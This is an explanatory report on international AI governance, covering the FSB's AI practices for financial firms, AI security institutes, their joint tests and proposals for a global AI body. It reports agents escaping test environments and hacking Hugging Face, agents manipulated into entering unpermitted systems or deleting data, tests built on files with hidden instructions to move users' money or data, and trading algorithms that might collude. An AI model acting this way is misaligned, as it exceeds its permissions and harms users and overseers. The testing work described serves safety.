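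The FSB was right to drop the comparison between AI agents and bank staff. A bank's controls on staff assume that employees fear dismissal or prosecution and understand what the bank would obviously not want. Employees also change little in the months after the bank vets them. But the FSB pointed out, in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that an agent's capabilities can change whenever it gains a new tool or receives a new prompt.

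The final version also asks firms to define clearly when an agent must seek approval. Regulators had new reasons for concern by then. In July, CNA reports, an OpenAI agent had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The FSB cites a large life insurer whose tests showed that agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

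### When every firm relies on the same models

The Financial Stability Board (2026) lists respondents including bank associations from the United States, Germany and Spain, as well as small AI firms and the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of regulators from developing countries. The GFMA (2026), a lobby group for large banks and securities firms, praised the FSB's leadership on the subject. Some of the smaller respondents thought the FSB had missed important risks.

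The FSB had warned that firms relying on the same models might behave alike and deepen a market fall. AI Standards Lab objected in its *Response to Consultation* that this warning left out collusion between algorithms and correlated errors. Trading programs can learn not to compete with one another even if nobody tells them to. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes because they often learn from similar data, so a bank that splits its business between two suppliers may be less protected than it thinks.

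The consultancy MSP Advisory made a related point about risk controls in its *Response to Consultation*. Suppose ten banks use ten different models to approve loans, but all check them with the same AI tool. The banks' lending would look independent, but any kind of fault the tool misses would get through at all ten. This objection matters more because the FSB itself recommends using AI to monitor AI.

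No bank can solve this problem alone, since it does not know which tools its competitors use. Under Practice 12, each firm should record its dependence on suppliers, and the draft suggests joint exercises with those suppliers. Only the authorities could combine these records into a picture of the whole system, and the 2025 survey had found many authorities at an early stage. DIGIT lists supplier risks among the subjects the FSB revised after the consultation. But the 12 practices are instructions to individual firms, so they mainly address what Tietmeyer called micro-prudential questions.

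### The sector bodies' own papers

The standard-setting bodies had already addressed much of this. IOSCO issued guidance in 2021 with six measures for securities firms and asset managers that use AI, such as making senior managers responsible for it and testing algorithms before use. It consulted on newer uses of AI in 2025 and published a toolkit for supervisors in May 2026. The IAIS explained in July 2025 how its existing principles for supervising insurers apply to AI, without adding new ones. The Basel Committee has mostly addressed AI as part of broader work. It discussed AI in a 2022 newsletter and a 2024 report on digital finance, and its 2025 principles on outside suppliers apply to AI companies as to any other supplier.

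The FSB describes its practices as "broadly compatible" with this work, and the June draft makes the connection mainly in footnotes. On cyber security and suppliers, for instance, it tells firms to adapt what the Basel Committee and the IAIS have already written. The FSB did not amend any sector paper, but it added a single list of practices for every kind of firm, which is useful to a group that owns both a bank and an insurer. Most of the coordination probably took place in Bowman's committee, where the leaders of all three bodies have seats.

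### Nine years or four months

The FSB published its final practices almost nine years after its first warning in November 2017, though that is a harsh measure of its speed because the technology was very different in 2017. It took 23 months from the 2024 report, about as long as it took to write its rule on loss-absorbing debt, which was much harder to agree because it set numerical minimums that cost banks money. The FSB finished four months after it had a public draft.

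The members could move quickly partly because they were committing to little. The FSB says that the practices are not an international standard and that firms may adapt them. The practices are addressed to firms, so countries have nothing specific to adopt and a peer review would have little to check. They may still have some force, since the June draft strongly encouraged firms' directors and senior managers to refer to them, and a supervisor could ask a bank why it had not. Their non-binding form also fits the advice that Quarles's group published the day before the final text, to start with broad principles when a risk is new.

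### Models before their release

The FSB did not design the 12 practices for frontier AI, though some would help firms respond to it, as Orrick (2026) notes. A bank can follow all of them and still face an attacker with a more capable model than its own.

Bailey addressed that problem in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August 2026. He called cyber risk the most immediate concern for the financial system and wrote that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). In a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, he warned that many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing how companies develop, release and deploy such models. He asked governments to support safe release as a priority. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial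 Stability* interprets this as a call to make developers test and secure their models before release, instead of leaving banks to contain the damage later.

The letter went to officials who mostly do not regulate AI developers. The Financial Stability Board (2026) said only that it was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". Its Charter lets it write standards where a gap threatens financial stability, and a dangerous model might well qualify. But its members could not use their powers over banks, markets and insurers to apply a rule on model release. Some countries let financial authorities oversee critical technology suppliers directly, but that power covers the services banks buy. Where governments test models before release, they generally rely on bodies outside the FSB, such as AI security institutes. Six weeks after the letter, Bailey wrote to the ministers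 again before their Bangkok meeting. The AI document he delivered was the finished set of practices for financial firms.

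## The bodies that test AI, write its standards and assess its risks

Responding to Bailey's warning about frontier models is mostly the job of bodies outside finance, and most of these were set up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### AI security institutes

An AI security institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Its main tool is the model evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers might check whether a model can break into a computer network or whether a user can talk it out of refusing a dangerous request.

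Britain opened the first institute, UK AISI, in 2023. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and had got AI systems to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. Some of the institute's published work is general, such as its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which tracks the capabilities of models released between 2022 and October 2025. In January 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government won't give a "running commentary" on which models the institute is testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

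The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*, CAISI is the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models, and NIST dropped the word "safety" from CAISI's name in 2025. Developers generally give both institutes access voluntarily and decide for themselves what to change after a test.

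### The network and its three joint tests

The institutes have had an international network since November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Germany are not members, though Germany issued a joint statement with Britain on AI safety in June 2026. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name reflects a narrower focus on the science of testing. NIST (2026) said that CAISI would also use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

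The members have published three joint tests, designed mainly to improve their methods. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics problems, reading questions and multilingual general knowledge. They used two software platforms and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The technical experts could then discuss how these choices affected the results.

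Singapore led the next exercise, in 2025, which tested whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated about 700 prompts into nine languages and gave them to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, usually by no more than 10 to 15 percentage points, and weakest against jailbreaking. The reported results came from a single run in each language, and only a few people checked most of the translations and scores, so small differences between languages mean little.

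The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. Of the ten members, only the United States did not take part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two anonymous models attempted 158 tasks in English and eight other languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as obtaining a fake passport. In others, the agent had a harmless task, but a file it opened contained hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to a stranger.

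One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. These low pass rates overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. In English, the agents tried but failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. In Farsi, the Canadian testers found that some harmful tasks went unfinished only because the agents were bad at using tools with Farsi text, which made the agents look safer than they were. The testers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

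Two further models graded the agents, and human annotators checked their grades. The graders disagreed with the humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually too lenient. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, both graders classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. These disagreements matter for any international testing scheme, because automatic grading is the cheapest way to test many models in many languages.

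Britain led the other part of the exercise, on hacking. The testers gave two open models 119 practice problems and changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes. Raising the randomness of the answers made one model worse and hardly affected the other. In 13% to 40% of the failed tasks, the agents had run into faults in the test environment, so the scores may have understated their abilities.

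The same few institutes did most of the technical work in the three joint tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, compared the members' roles and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the 2025 agent test, but no record shows Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose this role. By November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no later joint test.

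The network finished its first common guidance in July 2026, as it gathered in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers who use existing, automatically graded tests. It recommends, for instance, comparing a sample of the automatic grades with human judgements and watching for models whose training data included the questions. The guidance excludes tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and the interpretation of results, so it does not cover many of the most serious concerns about frontier models. The members plan to work on agents next.

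### The dispute over early access

The British institute's influence depends on getting access to models before their public release, and in September 2026 it briefly lost some of that access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access, but that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

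On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI testing institute until American officials had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official defended it on the grounds that "they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had spent that week at the United Nations promoting the institute as a leader in international AI safety.

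The administration reversed the request within three weeks. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced on 12 October that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release. Asked how long this would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A request alone had been enough to put a close ally's access in doubt.

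### Technical standards

Separate bodies write technical standards for AI, and some of these standards have more legal force than the institutes' tests. Two private standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, set up the worldwide subcommittee, SC 42, in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, including China's, and most of its drafters are experts from companies, universities and governments. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its use or development of AI. A company can pay an auditor to certify that it complies, but the certificate covers the company's procedures and does not limit what its models may be able to do.

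In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards to support the EU AI Act's rules on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. The European Commission asked for the standards in 2023, and the committee missed the original deadline of April 2025. Once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act. Companies can choose not to follow the standard, but they must then prove their compliance some other way. For general-purpose models, the EU relies on a code of practice that developers can sign. The code's safety chapter requires developers' evaluations to be reproducible and to reflect real conditions, as NAAIMES notes.

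NIST writes voluntary guidance for the United States, including a widely used framework for managing AI risks. According to a NIST announcement of May 2026, its consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations prepares "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST passes to private standards bodies. The network's guidance on automated tests builds on a NIST draft. American officials therefore influence international methods even when they take no part in a joint test.

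### Assessing the risks

Two groups of scientists summarise the evidence on AI risk for governments. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, about 100 experts contribute, and some 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. It reviews published research and makes no policy recommendations.

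The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar task and a broader mandate. The General Assembly set its terms in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, with the United States voting against. The panel released its first assessment on 1 July 2026. Its members serve as individuals, and no government has to act on their findings. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies and civil society organisations, criticises scientific efforts of this kind for moving "largely in isolation". She wants the panel to work with the testing network.

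Both groups help establish what researchers know, but neither has an equivalent of the confidential data that bank supervisors bring to the FSB's vulnerabilities committee. The closest match would be developers' unpublished test results, and developers decide who sees them.

### Policy forums and company reports

The OECD, a member of the FSB, adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019. More than 40 governments have endorsed them, though they are not legally binding. The OECD also counts AI incidents, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) uses its data to show a rise from about 400 incidents in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The OECD draws these figures from news reports, so part of the increase probably reflects greater press attention.

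Since 2025 the OECD has also run a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they test models, protect them from theft and handle risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. Readers can compare the answers, but nobody checks them the way the FSB's peer reviewers check a country's answers.

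The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The Partnership on AI describes it as a meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society to discuss international cooperation. It is the only one of these forums open to every UN member, but it does not write rules.

### Industry and the pledges of autumn 2026

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes technical papers on safety practices. Its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but the Forum cannot discipline them.

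On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should set up internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

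NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. The missing standards may be the more serious problem, because auditors of frontier models would have to decide what counts as an adequate control, whereas a bank's auditor can check its accounts against published accounting rules.

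Six countries signed the Paris Call for AI safety at its launch on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken*. Companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI also signed, but Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models that would draw on NAAIMES, focusing particularly on cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI systems. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers undertook to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build in ways to shut them down.

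These promises are more specific than the White House ones, and the repository could give governments something like the figures the Basel Committee publishes on large banks. But the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Of the testing network's ten members, only Canada and France were among the first signatories. The British and Japanese leaders and the US Treasury secretary attended but did not sign, and Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

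### Financial counterparts

Most of the functions that financial bodies perform have some equivalent in AI, but it is usually weaker.

| Function | In finance | In AI | What AI lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining individual firms | Bank supervisors | AI security institutes | In most countries, a legal right to inspect and to order changes |
| Agreeing common rules | Basel Committee, IOSCO, IAIS | NAAIMES | Agreed minimums, and members able to enforce them |
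| Writing technical standards | International accounting standards board | SC 42, JTC 21, NIST | Standards for how dangerous a model may be |
| Assessing risk to the whole system | FSB's vulnerabilities committee, IMF | International AI Safety Report, UN panel | Confidential data from supervisors |
| Public reporting by firms | Banks' published capital figures | Hiroshima framework | Independent checks |
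| Political direction | G20 | G7, OECD, UN dialogue | One forum that commissions work and receives the results |
| Representing industry | Institute of International Finance | Frontier Model Forum | Little |
| Reviewing countries' rules | FSB and Basel Committee reviews, IMF–World Bank assessments | None | The whole function |
| Listing countries that fall short | FATF | None | The whole function |
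| Coordinating the other bodies | FSB | None | The whole function |

### Testing without the power to give orders

The table's first two rows matter most for a coordinating board. The Basel Committee's standards are not legally binding, but its members supervise banks and can usually enforce the standards at home. When the British institute finds that a safeguard fails, it can tell the developer and the government, but it cannot delay the model's release.

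There are exceptions. The EU's member of the testing network is the European Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act. From August 2026 the Act lets the Commission demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them itself and require developers to withdraw them from the EU market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. China's regulations include safety assessments for AI-generated content, as Zeng and colleagues note, but China does not belong to the network.

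The United States has shown that it can stop a release, though by a different route. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company then took both models down for everyone. The restrictions lasted until about the end of the month, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). CAISI belongs to the same department, but the order was a national security measure and did not follow from a developer failing a published test. An executive order signed around the same time lets the government vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and describes developers' participation as voluntary. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the White House discussed its rules for frontier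 models with the largest companies and kept the text private, which annoyed smaller developers. Other governments cannot adopt these rules while the text is private.

The lack of legal powers may have helped the institutes, because a developer has less to fear from showing an unreleased model to testers who cannot punish it. Britain's institute built its relationships with the companies on that basis. Not every member of the FSB has legal powers either. The accounting standards board cannot order a company to do anything, but many countries' laws require companies to follow its standards.

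The institutes' tests could gain legal force in the same way if regulators such as the AI Office relied on them. But the testing network has no pass mark comparable to the Basel accord's minimum capital requirement, and its guidance covers neither the interpretation of results nor most tests for dangerous behaviour. Regulators would therefore have to agree on a common test before they could enforce one.

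## Proposals for an AI body modelled on the Financial Stability Board

AI has testers, standard-writers and panels of scientists, but no body to coordinate their work. People have proposed one since 2019, often under a name similar to the FSB's. Their plans differ over who would belong, what the body would do, and what it could do to those who ignored it.

The FSB's design is a useful benchmark for these proposals. It coordinates public authorities and standard-setters but has few ways to press them beyond publicity and peer disapproval. It does not inspect banks, approve financial products or restrict trade.

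### Three early plans

In October 2019 Robert Fay, a former Bank of Canada official, proposed a Digital Stability Board. Fay worked at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and his main concern was large online platforms such as Facebook. The previous year, newspapers had revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The case raised questions about privacy, elections and market power, and in most countries a different regulator handled each. The think tank's founder, Jim Balsillie, who had run the company that made the BlackBerry, had asked a meeting of parliamentarians in Ottawa in May 2019 for a new institution to deal with digital cooperation and stability.

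Fay's board would coordinate standards and regulation across fields such as data, AI, social media content and competition. It would also watch for new dangers and pass its work on to bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Countries could adapt the common principles to their own values, and companies and civil society groups would contribute alongside regulators. Fay developed the idea in a chapter of Martin Moore and Damian Tambini's book *Regulating Big Tech* (2021).

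This plan is probably the closest copy of the FSB among the proposals, but its weakness was the shortage of established standard-setters for the board to coordinate. Competition and privacy regulators had international networks in 2019, but neither network had a rulebook comparable to the Basel Committee's. A digital board would often have had no equivalent of the experienced rule-writing committee to which the FSB could refer a problem.

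Four years later, *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, called for a Geotechnology Stability Board. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and was running another AI company, Inflection AI, at the time. They described their approach as "technoprudential", by analogy with macro-prudential oversight in finance.

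Bremmer and Suleyman proposed the board as one of three arrangements. A scientific body would give governments a shared account of what AI can do, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The United States and China would negotiate limits, drawing on the experience of nuclear arms control. The board would respond to the crises that happened anyway. It would have the support of national regulators and standard-setters, pool their expertise, and try to stop an AI emergency from spreading. It would also deal directly with the largest technology companies, which Bremmer and Suleyman compared to systemically important banks. With governments behind it, the board could make it harder for a company to escape rules by moving its headquarters.

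The FSB helps its members plan for the failure of a large cross-border bank, but it does not run the response when one fails. The Swiss authorities managed the fall of Credit Suisse themselves. To respond to crises, Bremmer and Suleyman's board would have needed staff and money that the FSB lacks, or members willing to lend them in an emergency.

Bremmer later sat on the UN's advisory body on AI. In its final report, in September 2024, the body recommended the scientific panel and global dialogue that the UN has since created, but chose not to recommend an international AI agency.

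The third early plan gave companies the most power. In September 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed a Forum on AI Risk and Resilience under the G20. The Forum would address criminal and terrorist use of AI, serious harm to society, and governments' use of AI to interfere in other countries.

Companies would have votes in the Forum, whereas banks can comment on FSB drafts but have no seat. The plan provided for double-weighted voting rather than the Plenary's consensus rule, which could have let a single company hold up a rule aimed at itself. The best-known system with a similar name belongs to the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in poorer countries. A formal vote there needs 60% of the member countries and also 60% of the money that donors have contributed,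 so neither a large number of countries nor a few large donors can pass a proposal alone. Double weighting in an AI body could similarly prevent companies from outvoting governments, or the reverse.

The Project also kept peer review, which would work differently with companies taking part. Most FSB reviewers know that their own country will be reviewed too. A company has no national rules to review, but it would have a strong interest in how reviewers judged the countries where it does business.

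By March 2024 there were several plans for an international AI body, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, sorted by function. Some would provide scientific knowledge, some would promote common standards and align national rules, and others would share the benefits of AI with poorer countries. The FSB's experience is mostly relevant to standards and national rules. The FSB is a poor model for sharing benefits because it has no money to distribute and most poor countries have no seat on it.

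### Carney's technology stability board

No government backed any of the early plans. In 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister since March 2025, supported the idea. He had chaired the FSB while it wrote its rules on loss-absorbing debt.

Carney began publicly comparing AI to finance after the American order of 12 June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Two days later he told reporters in Ireland that the episode showed the danger of depending on a few powerful models. He compared this dependence to the links between banks in 2008, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The comparison fits in one way, because companies that had never dealt with each other lost the same service on the same day.

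That week the leaders of the G7 met the heads of several AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a forum in which countries could agree standards for AI. Hemmadi (2026) reported in the Canadian publication The Logic that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said Carney had compared Altman's idea to the FSB. On Lehane's account, the FSB comparison was first applied to a plan from a company that the new body would oversee. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, described a consensus on aligning standards "between the democracies".

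Carney adopted the proposal in an interview with Bloomberg, which Giornale di Brescia's *Carney propone organismo globale per la stabilità tecnologica per l'IA* reported on 14 September. He said that countries needed to coordinate and that "ultimately" a "technology stability board" along the lines of the FSB "would make sense", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). "Ultimately" suggests that he saw the board as the eventual goal of cooperation, and he did not describe its members or powers in those remarks.

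The timing helped the idea, because the previous weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to coordinate on slowing AI development, and Altman had agreed. But the timing also raised suspicions about who would benefit. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, said the calls to slow down were coming from leading companies that wanted to stay ahead. Gomez objected to Amodei's request that the United States loosen its antitrust rules so that companies could work together on safety, because he thought a few Silicon Valley companies should not be "setting the bar" for everyone else. Both objections would be stronger against a body in which the leading developers had votes.

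Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, gave the most specific account of the board. On 22 September, after talking to his G7 counterparts, he said it would evaluate AI models before release to check that they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, he had also called a meeting of G20 ministers on safety the previous Friday, and nobody had yet launched or announced such a body.

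Solomon was describing something quite unlike the FSB, which has never examined a bank's loans or tested a trading program. Even the Basel Committee, which grades countries' rules, leaves the inspection of banks to national supervisors. A board that tested products itself would need engineers, computing power and a right to see unreleased models. The FSB has 40 staff and relies on information its members already hold. Solomon may have meant only that the board would agree on the tests and national institutes would run them. His statement that safe AI "will require global regulation in the sense of model testing and evaluation" could mean either.

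Testing would also do little about the danger Carney described in June. Anthropic's customers lost their service because a government intervened, and no pre-release test would have given them a replacement. A board modelled on the FSB might instead identify the models on which too many organisations depend, much as the FSB lists the banks whose failure would do the most damage, and ask the models' users to plan for losing access. The closest idea in the early plans is Bremmer and Suleyman's comparison of technology companies to systemically important banks.

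Canada avoided claiming the project as its own. Asked whether the country would lead it, Solomon replied that these were not conversations "that one country is trying to take credit for". A week later he answered a similar question by pointing to Canada's own proposed rules on chatbots and its $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. Canada may have held back for tactical reasons, since Carney needed the agreement of governments that might not want a Canadian scheme, but this also left no country responsible for producing a draft.

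The proposal had become more modest by November. On the 18th, at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen, Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" and said that he had discussed a framework with China's president, Xi Jinping. He said the aim should be "at a minimum" to develop monitoring methods and share lessons from AI incidents, according to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*. According to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), the Canadian government's summary of the meeting with Xi recorded an agreement to strengthen cooperation but included no mechanism or timetable.

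This smaller version is closer to the real FSB than Solomon's. Pooling information about incidents and agreeing on how to watch for new ones is roughly what the FSB's vulnerabilities committee does. The possible membership had also widened. In June the discussion was about democracies, and by November Carney was discussing it with China. The FSB's predecessor changed in a similar way, though it took ten years and a financial crisis to expand from a group of rich countries to one that included China, India and Brazil.

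### Certifying countries and restricting trade

Other proposals borrow from the FATF and its public lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Shlomit Wagman, who worked on the FATF's standards and helped lead its efforts against the financing of Islamic State, argued for this model in Fortune in May 2026. The FATF combined common standards, duties for governments and companies, expert review and real consequences without waiting decades for countries to ratify a treaty. Wagman thinks this changed behaviour because the coalition was wide enough to make evasion costly.

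The most developed plan of this kind appears in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or individual AI systems. A country would qualify if its regulation of civilian AI met the international standard, and its regulators would then deal with the companies.

Import rules would make certification valuable. Suppose a developer in an uncertified country trains a model, and a Spanish company builds medical-records software on it. Countries that had adopted the import rules would refuse the software because part of it came from an uncertified country. The Spanish company would then have a reason to choose another model, and the developer would have a reason to ask its government for better rules. Trager and colleagues added that countries could also refuse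 to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. The organisation could make both kinds of restriction a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate. Their proposal drew on the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping as well as on the FATF.

Trager returned to the plan in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. By then he could point to the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and worked together. Trager (2026) thought a binding treaty between the United States and China unlikely for now, but argued that governments could build a standard-setting body within months. Leaders or ministers would create it by declaration, as the G7 created the FATF with a short paragraph in a summit communiqué.

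The body's members would agree on safety standards and write them into their own law. The standards might forbid models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require developers to accept outside monitoring and safety evaluations. They might also allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI with little human involvement, only if it is strictly supervised and people can stop it. Trager wants the body to revise its standards quickly after new incidents, as the FATF did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

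The body would check whether a country had adopted the standards by reading its public laws, and no international inspector would visit a developer. It could monitor companies using data from the cloud providers that supply their computing power, and some developers would agree to share information directly. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. Trager names the goods that several members could withhold: Dutch machines for printing chips, German optical equipment, South Korean memory, and Japanese and Taiwanese materials for making chips. Most of this pressure would come from countries other than the United States and China, and Trager expects both to join, particularly if their trading partners do.

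Trager's proposed AI stability organisation resembles the FSB in name and in parts of its design. Governments would found it without a treaty, and it would assess countries' rules, leaving companies to national regulators. The main difference is that Trager's proposal includes trade restrictions, whereas the toughest measure in the FSB's toolbox for non-cooperative countries is excluding their officials from supervisory colleges.

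The plan is also tougher than the FATF in some respects. Much of the damage from a FATF listing comes from banks that withdraw voluntarily, mostly to protect themselves. Trager attributes this to the fines they risk and their need for access to dollars. An AI body would rely much more on governments, which would have to forbid their own companies to sell. If the Dutch government stopped exports of chip-making machines, for example, it would be acting directly against one of the country's most valuable companies.

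Reading a country's laws would not show whether it enforces them, and the FATF's assessors examine both. Cloud providers' data could help show this, since it might reveal a large training run that a developer had not reported to its own regulator.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr have suggested a related form of pressure that depends on customers more than on suppliers. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they argued that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU should open their combined markets only to companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. A developer could then gain access by submitting its model, whatever its home government did, whereas Trager's plan would shut out a careful developer in an uncertified country until that country changed its law.

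### An American regulator, a UN institution and a British compact

Rival designs are modelled on other institutions. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published a plan for an American-led Frontier AI Standards Body. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, his model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, non-profit organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines the brokers, and can fine or expel them. Most brokers who deal with the public have to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises the organisation's work.

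A body that followed this model closely would have much more power over companies than the FSB has over anyone. Because the industry would fund it, it could also pay specialists more than governments usually do. But its authority would come from American law, so other countries would have to decide whether to trust tests they did not control. Britain briefly lost access to unreleased models in September, which gives them a reason to hesitate.

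Several governments would prefer an institution under the UN. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that 20 countries, including Finland, Norway, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement on 22 September, which Carney also signed. The signatories asked UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of ability agreed in advance, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, beyond which a model needs special precautions.

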